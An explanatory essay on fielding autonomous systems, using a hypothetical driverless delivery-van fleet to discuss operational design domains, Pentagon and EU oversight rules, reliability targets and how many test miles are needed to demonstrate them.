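# Fielding autonomous systems: reliability, limits of competence and the ability to intervene

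## Engineering requirements and operational requirements

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without continuous human control. Examples include driverless taxis, some missiles, some underwater survey craft, and software agents, which are AI models that pursue a task by using computer tools over many steps. Fielding such a system means moving it from trials into ordinary service, among people who did not build it. The system is fit to be fielded if it performs reliably under stated conditions, someone can check that it continues to do so in service, and something safe happens when those conditions no longer hold.

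Autonomy differs from artificial intelligence, although people often use the words interchangeably. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers both systems whose decisions come from machine learning and systems that run on complex programmed rules. It excludes decision aids that only advise a person.

Whether a system is autonomous or semi-autonomous also depends on the orders its operators work under. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, a drone from the US defence company Anduril. The company has marketed it as having an "operator on the loop", meaning that the drone can run a whole mission while a person watches and can step in. Used this way, the drone is autonomous. But according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator has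 had to make the final call on whether to attack, which makes the drone semi-autonomous under that procedure.

Most of the difficulties are easier to see in a more ordinary machine. A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 driverless delivery vans, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would cover 50 million miles a year. A fault that appears once in a million miles would affect a single van about once in 20 years, but it would occur about 50 times a year across the fleet.

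### A van that meets its specification and fails

An engineering requirement is a property the system must have when it leaves the builder, such as a braking distance or a failure rate. Engineers check it against a specification. An operational requirement is a result that the system, its operators and its procedures must achieve together under real conditions.

Suppose the specification for the vans contains these engineering requirements. From 30 mph, a van must stop within 20 metres on a dry road and within 30 metres on a wet one. Its forward sensor must detect a person at 50 metres through a clean cover. The stopping distance is

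$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is the speed (30 mph is 13.4 metres per second), $t$ is the delay before the brakes act (half a second) and $a$ is the deceleration (7 metres per second squared on a dry road, 4 on a wet one). That comes to 19.5 metres dry and 29.2 metres wet, so every van passes.

The operational requirement is that the fleet delivers parcels all year without hitting anyone, using the depot crews the operator actually employs. In winter, salt spray leaves a film on the sensor covers. The specification assumed that depot staff would wash the covers every night, but the night shift has lost half its people and now washes them once a week. Through the film, the sensor detects a person only within 25 metres.

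| Road | Sensor cover | Distance needed to stop | Distance at which the van detects a person | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Clean | 19.5 m | 50 m | Stops in time |
| Wet | Clean | 29.2 m | 50 m | Stops in time |
| Dry | Filmed | 19.5 m | 25 m | Stops in time |
| Wet | Filmed | 29.2 m | 25 m | Hits the person at about 13 mph |

No component has broken, and the van would pass the track test again if an investigator cleaned the cover. The problem can go unnoticed for weeks, because a van with a dirty cover still stops in time on a dry road.

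The declared envelope is the set of conditions and tasks for which the designer or operator says the system may be used. (In automated driving, the conditions part of this envelope is called the operational design domain, or ODD.) The competence envelope is the set in which the system actually meets its reliability requirement. The operator had declared the vans usable on wet roads at up to 30 mph, but by the formula above, a van with a filmed cover can stop within 25 metres on a wet road only at speeds up to about 27 mph. When the washing stopped, the competence envelope shrank but the declared envelope did not change. The opposite mismatch, where a system could safely do more than its operator allows, costs the operator money but does not injure anyone.

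Keeping the cover clean is an operational requirement if the operator restores the night shift, and an engineering requirement if the builder fits washer jets. Someone has to decide which it is and write it down. Otherwise the builder will assume that the depot washes the cover, and the depot will treat a dirty cover as a cosmetic problem.

### Why reliability does not belong to the machine alone

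Reliability is the probability of performing a stated task without failure, under stated conditions, for a stated time or amount of use. Engineers call that amount of use the exposure, and they may count it in miles, hours or events such as encounters with a road closure. In symbols:

$$R(x) = P(\text{no failure during exposure } x \mid \text{task, conditions})$$

A failure rate applies only to the operating conditions for which it is stated. Suppose a fleet of autonomous delivery vans fails once in 100,000 deliveries in the suburbs and once in 10,000 in the city centre. If nine deliveries in ten are suburban, the fleet fails 1.9 times per 100,000 deliveries. If the operator then wins a contract that makes half the deliveries central, the rate rises to 5.5, nearly three times as high, even though the vans are unchanged.

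Even a brake valve's failure rate depends on how its owner uses and maintains it. The valve's data sheet specifies a temperature range, a pressure range and a maintenance interval, and the rate holds only within them. People stop mentioning these conditions because a valve rarely operates outside them. An autonomous van on public roads operates outside its test conditions every day, and those conditions include the people who load it, clean it and answer its calls for help.

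The Pentagon has applied the same thinking to weapons that shoot down drones. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September 2026 to speed up their fielding, and the department reissued it in November, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The memorandum's standard for success is almost purely an operational requirement. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, buying, testing or delivering a system does not count as a success unless operators can use it lawfully and safely, which requires the right personnel, policies, permissions and training.

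The memorandum also bars the armed services from repeating a weapon's safety review for a use that an earlier review covered, unless a significant change has introduced a new risk. Approvers must reuse one another's test results for commanders who face the same threat. These rules are sound to the extent that the use is the same. Two bases can face the same drones and still differ in radio traffic, nearby housing or crew experience, and any of these could change how well the weapon works or what it hits when it misses.

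### Verification, validation and the two stages of testing

Verification checks whether a system conforms to its specification, and validation checks whether it is fit for its use. The vans passed their braking tests, which were verification. Validation would have meant running some of them through a winter from a real depot with the real night shift, which might well have exposed the film on the covers. When a system passes verification but fails validation, the fault usually lies in the specification or in an assumption behind it.

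Engineers run developmental testing while a system is still being designed and built, to find faults and to check whether the design does what they intended. In operational testing, the system's ordinary users operate it in conditions as close as possible to those of service. The distinction resembles the one between verification and validation, but it concerns who tests and when, and the two do not correspond exactly. For example, a developer who invites depot staff to try an early prototype is doing validation during developmental testing. The Department of Defense guidebook covers a longer sequence, from contractor testing through developmental and operational testing to tests after the military has accepted the system. It treats developmental testing as a continuum, repeated as the system's abilities grow.

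Autonomy widens the gap between specification and use. A human driver who cannot see through the windscreen washes it, so the specification does not have to mention it. People make many such small corrections without noticing. Without a driver, someone has to foresee each one and either build it into the machine or assign it to a person. The guidebook states that when a system takes physical actions without human control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester. It also warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, inconsistent or untestable, partly because behaviour is hard to specify. Where a system contains components whose workings nobody can inspect, its performance in untested situations is unknown.

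### Directive 3000.09

Official rules on autonomous systems tend to list engineering and operational requirements together without distinguishing them. The main American example is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It governs autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further intervention once an operator has activated them, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It does not apply to unarmed platforms or cyber tools.

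Some clauses of DoD Directive 3000.09 set requirements that engineers can build into the weapon. It must resist tampering, and its controls must show trained operators its status and give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If it cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or obtain further input from an operator. Other clauses concern how the weapon is used and performs in the field. They require training and doctrine, as well as testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works in realistic environments against opponents who adapt to it. The department's summary, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, combines both kinds of requirement in stating that a weapon must have demonstrated reliability, effectiveness and suitability, among other qualities, "under realistic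 conditions".

The best-known clause is also the hardest to classify as an engineering or operational requirement. It requires designers to make weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. This reads as a design requirement, and a designer can provide a clear display and a pause before firing, but whether anyone exercises judgment during the pause depends on training, workload and the time available. The phrase also has no agreed definition. Just Security recounts that in 2016 the US mission to the United Nations said the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment changes with the environment.

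Under the directive, most autonomous weapons outside a few defensive and non-lethal categories need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The officials must review a later version afresh if changes to its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures are substantial enough to put it outside the earlier approval. Commanders must also use each weapon consistently with its design, testing, certification and operator training. The approval therefore covers a declared envelope, which a commander may not extend alone.

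The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "the establishment of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but that paragraph gives no figure. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Emil Michael, who holds that office, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2026 that policy would have to account for different levels of risk. His examples were a machine that looks for sea mines and an interceptor that has to hit a missile within 90 seconds of launch. No single failure rate would suit both, which is a decent argument for leaving the figure open, but each kind of system still needs a threshold. Without one, a test team can describe how a weapon performed but cannot say whether it failed.

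Michael also said that the directive "absolutely needs updating". On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to rewrite it within 90 days, by about 3 September. As of early December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon has issued the revision, and the latest confirmed text is the 2023 edition.

### The Senate text

Congress has meanwhile tried to write similar requirements into law. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, that includes a framework for autonomous weapons. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) lists the framework's main requirements. Human operators must be able to supervise the weapon and to intervene or stop its action. Fail-safe mechanisms must allow manual control, and controllers must receive adequate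 monitoring data. The weapon must keep records of how it selected its targets.

Each of these requirements has an engineering part that a tester can check, such as whether the stop command exists and the data arrive. The operational part is much harder to secure, because it requires that a person is watching, understands the data and has time to act. A mechanism that passes control to a person is safe only if someone is ready to take it. The committee would make the Pentagon's office for operational testing responsible for ensuring that the weapons work as expected in realistic environments, but the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

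The committee's language largely follows a bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. According to Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026), a memo on that bill described human oversight and a manual override as necessary "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". In the summary from the Office of Senator Coons (2026), operators keep the ability to monitor and deactivate the systems, with no such end point. Under the memo's version, an engineering measurement would end an operational safeguard. Whether that was safe would depend on the threshold, who set it and whether the tests behind it resembled real use. The van example suggests caution, since a fleet can have a good test record and still become unreliable when the depot stops washing the sensors in winter.

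The Senate text is not law. A vote to begin debate in the full Senate failed by 50 to 46 on 14 July, and the House passed its own version by 219 to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Liang notes that the House committee's draft would have the Pentagon update its directive and decide more of the detail itself. Staff began reconciling the House bill with the Senate committee's draft in September, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) expected no floor vote before December. Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reported that the bill was still in final negotiations on 2 December.

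### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act is the most developed civilian rule on human oversight. It applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. The Act excludes military systems and leaves most rules for road vehicles to vehicle-approval law, so Article 14 does not cover the weapons discussed above and does not directly cover a delivery van.

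Article 14 comes closer than the American texts to separating the two kinds of requirement. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or has it developed, must either build oversight measures into the product or identify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to put in place. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), override its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. A stop button is a design feature, but resistance to automation bias depends at least as much on the staff and how their employer organises the work. A separate article obliges deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Here too, the measures need only be proportionate to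 the risk, the level of autonomy and the context. Article 14 does not specify how often an overseer must catch an error or how quickly the system must halt.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems and a year later for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

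## Writing down where the system is competent

A commander can keep a weapon within its approved use, and an overseer can know an AI system's limits, only if someone has written down the declared envelope in a form people can check. This takes five steps.

1. List the attributes of the place, the weather, the traffic and the data connection that could affect the system. (For a software agent, the list would cover the tools, accounts and files it may use.)
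2. Set the permitted values of each attribute, in units that someone can measure.
3. List the tasks the system must carry out and the events it must handle while doing them.
4. Name the sensor or data source that will show each attribute in service.
5. Set a margin before each limit, so that the system starts to respond while it is still inside.

After naming the sources, the writer often has to return to the first step. If the delivery vans have no instrument that can tell wet roads from icy roads, the operator has to install one, rely on temperature forecasts, or keep the vans at the depot on freezing days.

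### ISO 34503 and the formal definition of an ODD

Automated driving has a detailed international standard for the first two steps. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), usually called ISO 34503, sorts the attributes of an operational design domain (ODD) into three groups. Scenery covers whatever stays in one place, such as roads, junctions and traffic lights. Environmental conditions cover weather, light, airborne particles and connectivity. Dynamic elements are things that move, including the vehicle itself. Each group divides into finer attributes, and whoever writes the ODD decides how much detail to include.

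An ODD that lists a broad attribute includes everything that falls under it. An operator who writes only "rain" has declared the vehicle fit for heavy rain too. If the vehicle can cope only with light rain, the ODD should give the figure, which in ISO's example is less than 2.5 millimetres an hour. Likewise, listing a district includes every road in it except those the ODD explicitly excludes. One attribute can also limit another. In ISO's example, a vehicle has a top speed of 70 km/h on a dry day and 40 km/h in rain.

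The standard separates the ODD from two other domains. The target operational domain is the set of real conditions in the place where someone intends to use the vehicle, and the current operational domain is the set of conditions around the vehicle at a given moment. The standard is inconsistent about whether to expect the target domain to be larger or smaller than the ODD. ISO accepts that no ODD will cover everything a real place can contain, so the vehicle needs a safe response for conditions outside its ODD.

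Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, put these ideas into set notation. If attribute $i$ can take any value in a set $D_i$, the operational domain is every possible combination of values:

$$OD = D_1 \times D_2 \times \dots \times D_n$$

The ODD is the part of this domain that satisfies a list of statements. Shakeri's example has three: the road is a motorway, no pedestrians are present, and the speed is at most 60 km/h. If $c$ stands for the current conditions, the vehicle is inside its ODD exactly when all three statements are true of them:

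$$c \in ODD \iff S_1(c) \wedge S_2(c) \wedge S_3(c)$$

Notation exposes small inconsistencies that prose hides. Shakeri's sentence allows speeds up to 60 km/h, but the matching formula requires a speed below 60, so a car doing exactly 60 satisfies the sentence but not the formula. Shakeri also objects to the phrase "ODD taxonomy", which standards committees use for their lists of attributes. Those lists describe the world in general, whereas an ODD is specific to one vehicle and changes whenever its engineers change the sensors.

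The writer also needs a rule for attributes that the list leaves out. ASAM (2025), a vehicle-industry standards association, publishes OpenODD, a format for exchanging ODDs between organisations and their software tools. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) explains that OpenODD has a restrictive mode, which excludes anything the writer has not listed, and a permissive mode, which includes it. Under the permissive rule, an ODD that omits road types allows the vehicle onto every road. The restrictive rule is the safer default for a van on public streets. However, a van can apply an exclusion only if its sensors can detect the excluded condition, so a van without a smoke detector may drive into smoke under either rule.

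A list of roads and weather also leaves out the condition of the vehicle, such as the salt film on the van's sensor cover. HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) addresses this with a minimum equipment list, which names the subsystems that must be free of faults in a given mode. A system can then have several ODDs, each with its own equipment list, for use when something is degraded. A van with salt film on its sensor cover might keep its 30 mph limit on dry roads but drop to 25 mph on wet ones, where it needs about 21 metres to stop and can detect a person 25 metres away.

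*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes an "operational envelope" for ships, which adds the capabilities of the human operators and the fallbacks to the ODD used for driving. Such an envelope for the vans would have included the depot's night shift.

### Five attributes for the vans

Suppose the operator writes the following envelope for the vans. A real one would have many more rows.

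| Attribute | Possible values | Permitted values | Source | Point at which the van responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road type | Residential street, main urban road, industrial estate, dual carriageway | The first three | Map and satellite position | Last turning before a dual carriageway |
| Rainfall | None, light (under 2.5 mm/h), moderate, heavy | None, light | Rain gauge on the roof | 1.2 mm/h |
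| Light | Day, dusk, night | All three | Light sensor | None needed |
| People within 50 m | Under 10, 10 to 30, over 30 | Up to 30 | Van's own sensors | 25 people |
| Delay on the data connection | Under 100 ms, 100 to 300 ms, over 300 ms or no signal | Up to 300 ms | Modem | 250 ms |

The five attributes produce $4 \times 4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 432$ combinations, of which the envelope permits $3 \times 2 \times 3 \times 2 \times 2 = 72$. Adding ten more attributes with three values each would raise the total to about 25.5 million.

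Nobody can test every combination. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) starts from the same difficulty and concludes that tests must at least cover the essential scenarios of the original design. One common compromise is to test every pair of values together, which takes only nine well-chosen combinations for the vans. These tests would probably have caught the winter failure, which needed only a wet road and a filmed cover together, if someone had put the cover on the list. They could still miss a failure that needs three conditions at once.

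The last column contains the margins. ISO asks for a "sufficient time buffer" before an exit, which the writer has to turn into a number. A simple rule is

$$m = rt + e$$

where $m$ is the margin, $r$ is the fastest change to allow for, $t$ is the time the van needs to reach a safe stop, and $e$ is the largest error in the measurement. If rain can strengthen by 0.5 mm/h each minute, the van needs two minutes and the gauge can read 0.3 mm/h too low, the margin is 1.3 mm/h. The van therefore has to respond at 1.2 mm/h, and the operator gives up some service in rain the van could have handled.

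In a cloudburst, the rain might strengthen by 2.5 mm/h in one minute. The same rule then requires a margin of 5.3 mm/h, which is more than the limit itself, so no gauge setting would give enough warning. The operator would need a different source, such as rain radar, that shows the storm before it reaches the van.

### Why the envelope has to include events and behaviour

One of the vans might be on a main urban road at midday, in dry weather, with few people about and a good connection, when a police officer at the next junction waves traffic through a red light. All five attributes are within their limits, but the envelope doesn't specify what the van should do. Adding "police officer present" as a sixth attribute would settle only whether the van may be there. Someone would still have to specify that the officer's gestures override the traffic light, and what the van does if it cannot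 interpret them. Lanes closed for road works, a known difficulty for driverless cars, raise the same problem.

ISO 34503 handles such cases through scenarios, which combine a set of conditions with events and the behaviour of everyone on the road. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), who work for the driverless-truck company Torc Robotics, argue in *From Operational Design Domain to Action* that this leaves a gap, because an ODD describes where a vehicle may drive but not what it must be able to do there. They fill the gap with a list of 21 behaviours: eight for highways, eight for towns and five for depots and similar sites.

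A behaviour becomes testable once the writer attaches conditions and a pass mark. These turn the behaviour "change lanes" into a competency such as "change lanes in rain at 105 km/h, leaving a two-second gap". In a worked example, a truck has to change lanes at night in rain, on a slippery road, while another vehicle cuts in, leaving 1.5 seconds before a collision. The example increases the required gap by 20% for the rain and darkness, a figure meant only as an illustration.

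Each behaviour has to be tested under each set of conditions, so ten events across the vans' 72 permitted combinations of conditions would make 720 scenarios. Shinde and colleagues know of no published measure of how fully a set of tests covers a set of behaviours. They also found almost no public benchmarks for driving inside depots, where every delivery van starts and ends its day.

The authors call their list illustrative, and it has no entry for an officer directing traffic or for a closed road. An entry for the officer, in the same style, might require the van to stop at the line when a uniformed person in the junction signals to traffic, and to follow the gestures instead of the lights. If the van could not interpret a gesture within three seconds, it would stay where it was and request remote assistance, meaning advice or permission from a person elsewhere. It would pass the test if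 it never entered the junction against a signal to stop and moved off within ten seconds of a clear signal to go. An operator could instead have the vans always stop and ask, without interpreting gestures. That entry would be easier to test but would create more work for the people who answer the calls.

### The robot arm

Writing down behaviour is harder than writing down conditions. The Department of Defense guidebook of September 2025 gives the example of systems engineers who have to specify that a robot arm should avoid objects in its workspace while it grasps a tool.

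The engineers tend to write requirements that are either too detailed or too general. Some specify every detail, which leaves the designer of the autonomy nothing to design. Because these engineers are not specialists in autonomy, their rules are also likely to conflict. For example, they may say that the arm "shall not contact objects" and also that it "shall grasp the tool", although the tool is an object. If they replace the first rule with a list of things the arm must not touch, they leave a loophole, because no list can include everything that might enter the workspace. Other engineers strike out each requirement as untestable or too vague until only the most general one is left, which gives the designer too little information to work out what the arm needs to do.

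A rule that the van must never cross a solid white line would conflict with a rule that it must get past a lorry blocking its lane. A requirement to "drive considerately" avoids the conflict, but no tester could tell whether the van had met it. If the lorry had broken down and nothing was coming the other way, a human driver would cross the line without being told to.

The guidebook advises writers to describe what the system should achieve and to leave the method open unless it matters. It also tells them to define which decisions belong to the system, ask for the minimum capability the job needs, set measurable goals, check the requirements for conflicts, and record the operating constraints they have assumed. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) similarly recommends separating the capabilities an automated driving system needs from the design that provides them.

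For the arm, this advice might produce a requirement to pick up the tool within 20 seconds, touching only the tool and the bench, in 99 attempts out of 100, with unfamiliar objects placed in the workspace. A tester can count the successes, and the designer can still choose how the arm moves. The requirement still depends on which unfamiliar objects the tester chooses, so it moves the problem of the incomplete list into the test plan rather than removing it. There, the tester can change the objects between trials, and the designer cannot prepare for each one.

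### Certifying one task at a time

Task-based certification takes this approach further. Evaluators assess whether the system can perform a whole task in the setting where people will use it, instead of checking requirements one by one. The guidebook compares this to human training, in which people earn qualifications in stages.

The evaluators first break the task into subtasks and choose measures such as accuracy, completion time and safety. They then run realistic scenarios, including unexpected events, and use the results to revise both the system and the scenarios. If the system passes, they certify it for limited operations, but not for tasks in which it has not earned trust. For the vans, the first certificate might cover deliveries on residential streets by day in dry weather. Later ones could add rain, then night, then main roads.

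The method avoids the worst of the robot-arm problem, because a certificate for picking up a tool does not require a complete list of things to avoid. It also lets an operator start earning money and collecting experience before the system can do everything.

According to the guidebook, realistic scenarios and suitable measures take a long time to develop, and the work needs simulators, test sites and specialists. Judging performance on a complex task can be subjective, so two evaluators may disagree. The method also assumes that the system will keep gaining abilities, which some applications do not need.

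The comparison with human training has a weakness too. An examiner who watches a learner drive for 40 minutes can infer a good deal about how the learner will drive on unfamiliar streets, because people who can handle one junction can usually handle a similar one. A machine-learned system may handle the first junction and fail at a similar one because of a shadow or an unusual sign. Its certificate therefore has to specify the test conditions much more closely than a driving licence does, so the evaluators still have to write an envelope. The guidebook supports the method by reasoning alone and gives no figures on how certified systems have performed afterwards.

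### Narrow and wide envelopes

A narrow envelope is easier to support with evidence. Suppose the operator can carry out 7,200 test runs. If the runs are divided evenly, each of the vans' 72 permitted combinations gets 100. If the operator limits the vans to residential streets and industrial estates, by day and without rain, only eight combinations remain and each gets 900 runs.

A wide envelope also mixes conditions that place different demands on the system. *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs*, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, gives the example of a vehicle following another when rain begins, which may make a previously safe distance unsafe. If a van and the car ahead are both travelling at 30 mph and can both brake at 7 metres per second squared, the van needs a gap of 6.7 metres to cover its half-second delay. If rain cuts the van's braking to 4 and the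 car's to 5, the van needs 11.2 metres. A van that was safely 8 metres behind is now too close and needs time to drop back.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, measured how much an envelope loses when it stays close to the evidence. Their method builds an ODD from recorded operating conditions. Each recorded condition $i$ receives a score $\alpha_i(x)$, which is 1 at that exact condition and falls towards 0 as a new condition $x$ becomes less like it. The method combines the scores as

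$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N} (1 - \alpha_i(x))$$

and treats $x$ as inside the envelope if $\alpha(x)$ reaches a set threshold. A condition close to many recorded ones scores near 1, and a condition unlike any of them scores near 0.

The researchers tried this on the vertical and horizontal parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true envelope they already knew. More than 99% of the test conditions that the method admitted were inside the true envelope. However, it admitted only 46% to 66% of the test conditions inside that envelope, depending on the part of the system and the threshold, because the recordings did not cover large areas of the envelope. An operator who followed the result strictly would rarely use the system outside its envelope, but would also not use it in about a third to a half of the conditions it was meant for.

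Drawing a wider boundary around the same data is riskier. The simplest way is a convex hull, which is like an elastic band stretched around all the recorded points, so it also encloses any gaps between them. In a test where the researchers had ruled out one region, the hull wrongly included 54.7% of the points in that region. Their own method included 4.2%, falling to 0.55% when they labelled points there as off limits.

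Christensen and colleagues caution that dense data show where a system has operated, which may differ from where it is safe. If the vans had driven all winter with filmed covers, the records would include many drives on wet roads with filmed covers, and the method would place that combination inside the envelope.

The drawback of a narrow envelope is that the system leaves it more often, and every exit carries some risk. The expected number of collisions in a year is roughly

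$$H = M(\lambda + \rho q)$$

where $M$ is the miles driven, $\lambda$ is the collision rate per mile inside the envelope, $\rho$ is the number of exits per mile and $q$ is the chance that an exit ends in a collision. Suppose the fleet drives its 50 million miles a year under either envelope, with one collision per 10 million miles inside the narrow one and one per 4 million inside the wide one. Suppose also that a van leaves the narrow envelope every 100 miles and the wide one every 2,000.

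| | Narrow envelope | Wide envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions a year inside the envelope | 5 | 12.5 |
| Exits a year | 500,000 | 25,000 |
| Total collisions if one exit in 100,000 ends in one | 10 | 12.75 |
| Total collisions if one exit in 50,000 ends in one | 15 | 13 |

The narrow envelope is safer with the better fallback, but the wide envelope is safer with the worse one. The narrow envelope also produces about 1,370 exits a day, compared with 68 for the wide one, and a person will have to handle any that the vans cannot resolve themselves. An operator therefore cannot make a sensible choice between the two without knowing how often the vans stop safely when they leave the envelope.

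## Setting a reliability requirement and testing against it

The comparison of narrow and wide envelopes relied on assumed collision rates for the vans. An operator who has not yet run the fleet does not know the actual rates. The operator has to decide what rate would be acceptable and then find out whether the vans achieve it.

### Choosing the target

A reliability target needs to specify what counts as a failure, how severe it must be, and the exposure, such as miles driven, over which failures are counted. The definition of failure needs to be settled before testing. If a cyclist rides into the back of a stationary van and grazes a hand, an operator who decides afterwards whether that counts has a strong reason to leave it out. Suppose the operator counts every crash that injures anyone, whoever caused it, and allows one per million miles. The fleet drives 50 million miles a year, so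 the target permits 50 such crashes a year.

Counting failures per mile works when a failure can happen at any point in a journey. For a system that acts only occasionally, counting failures per occasion makes more sense. (Researchers who study software agents often break success rates down by task length.) *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reports that assessors of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain set a target of one failure per 1,000 demands for the main software-based protection system and one per 10,000 for its hard-wired backup. A demand is an occasion when the plant needs the system to act, so ten years with hardly any demands would provide almost no evidence about whether either system meets its target.

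The operator of the vans might write these limits:

| Failure | Exposure | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| A crash kills someone | Miles | 1.09 per 100 million |
| A crash injures someone | Miles | 1 per million |
| The van drives into a closed road | Encounters with a closure | 1 per 1,000 |
| The van blocks traffic for over ten minutes | Miles | 1 per 10,000 |

The limit for deaths is based on the rate for human drivers. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the American research organisation RAND, gives the US rates for 2013 as 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

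Replacing human drivers with vans that are "no worse than a human" should not increase harm, which makes the standard attractive, but it is difficult to choose the human baseline. The American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and was about 1.2 in 2024. A requirement tied to current human performance would have tightened by over a third between 1994 and 2013 without anyone deciding that it should. People also leave many crashes unreported, whereas a van can log every one, however minor. Kalra and Paddock's adjusted estimate for human drivers is 382 crashes per 100 million miles, twice the reported figure.

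The average also includes drivers that no delivery company would employ. Kalra and Paddock cite figures that link alcohol to 41% of fatal crashes, and motorcyclists die at about 20 times the overall rate per mile. The van replaces a sober courier on residential streets, who is probably a good deal safer than the national average.

An absolute limit avoids the moving benchmark, but someone has to justify the number. The operator can get most of the benefit of both approaches by calculating the human rate once, for similar drivers on similar roads, and writing it into the requirement as a fixed, dated figure. A review can change it later.

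### What an average hides

The operational profile describes how often each condition and task occurs in real use. As with the suburban and city-centre deliveries, an overall failure rate is an average weighted by that profile:

$$\lambda = \sum_i w_i \lambda_i$$

where $w_i$ is the share of miles driven in condition $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the failure rate there. A condition with a small share can have a terrible rate and barely affect the total.

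The wide envelope's rate of one collision per 4 million miles could be an average of two very different rates. Suppose the vans collide 10 times per million miles on wet roads with filmed sensor covers, which make up 1% of their miles, and 0.15 times per million miles elsewhere. The average is about 0.25 per million, well inside the limit even if every collision injures someone. But about 5 of the year's 12 collisions would happen in that 1% of driving. A 3-million-mile test with the same mix would include only 30,000 miles in those conditions, and would have a 74% chance of seeing no collisions in them.

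The driverless taxi company Waymo publishes a similarly uneven comparison with human drivers. As of March 2026, it counted 10 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the human benchmark of 262. It counted 57 front-to-rear injury crashes, only 44% fewer than the benchmark of 102. Those 57 made up about half of all the injury crashes in the categories listed. The counts do not show which vehicle ran into the other, so readers cannot tell from them whether the taxis brake in ways that surprise people or get hit while waiting.

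An operator can guard against a misleading average by setting a second limit for each hazardous condition, such as five injury crashes per million miles on wet roads with filmed covers. Testing even that looser limit in ordinary traffic takes about 600,000 failure-free miles in the condition. The fleet would have to drive 60 million miles overall to accumulate them, which would take more than a year.

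### How long a test has to be

That figure of 600,000 miles comes from a short calculation. If the vans fail at a constant rate $\lambda$ per mile, and each mile is independent of the others, the chance of driving $n$ miles without a failure is

$$(1-\lambda)^n \approx e^{-\lambda n}$$

The tester wants a van that is only just unacceptable to have little chance of passing. For a confidence level $C$, that chance must be at most $1-C$ when $\lambda$ equals the limit. Setting $e^{-\lambda n} = 1-C$ and solving for $n$ gives

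$$n = \frac{-\ln(1-C)}{\lambda}$$

At 95% confidence, the numerator is $-\ln(0.05)$, or about 3.0. Testing against a limit of one injury crash per million miles therefore requires 3 million miles without an injury crash, which the fleet can drive in 22 days. Kalra and Paddock's limit of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles requires 275 million miles without a death, which would take the whole fleet 5.5 years. The limit for road closures requires 3,000 encounters without a mistake.

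Here, "95% confidence" means that a fleet of vans with exactly the limiting rate would pass the test only 5% of the time. The probability that a fleet that has passed is acceptable can be higher or lower than 95%, because it also depends on how likely the fleet was to be acceptable before the test.

The test is also hard on good vans. A fleet that injures people at half the permitted rate has only a 22% chance of driving 3 million miles without an injury crash. Even at a tenth of the permitted rate, it would fail about one time in four. The operator can reduce this risk by allowing some failures in a longer test. With $k$ failures allowed, the required number of miles satisfies

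$$e^{-\lambda n}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\frac{(\lambda n)^i}{i!} = 1-C$$

For $k=1$ and 95% confidence, this becomes $e^{-m}(1+m)=0.05$, where $m=\lambda n$, which gives $m = 4.7$. One failure therefore raises the factor from 3.0 to 4.7.

| Failures allowed | Factor | Time to test the injury limit | Time to test the death limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 22 days | 5.5 years |
| 1 | 4.7 | 35 days | 8.7 years |
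| 2 | 6.3 | 46 days | 11.6 years |
| 3 | 7.8 | 57 days | 14.2 years |

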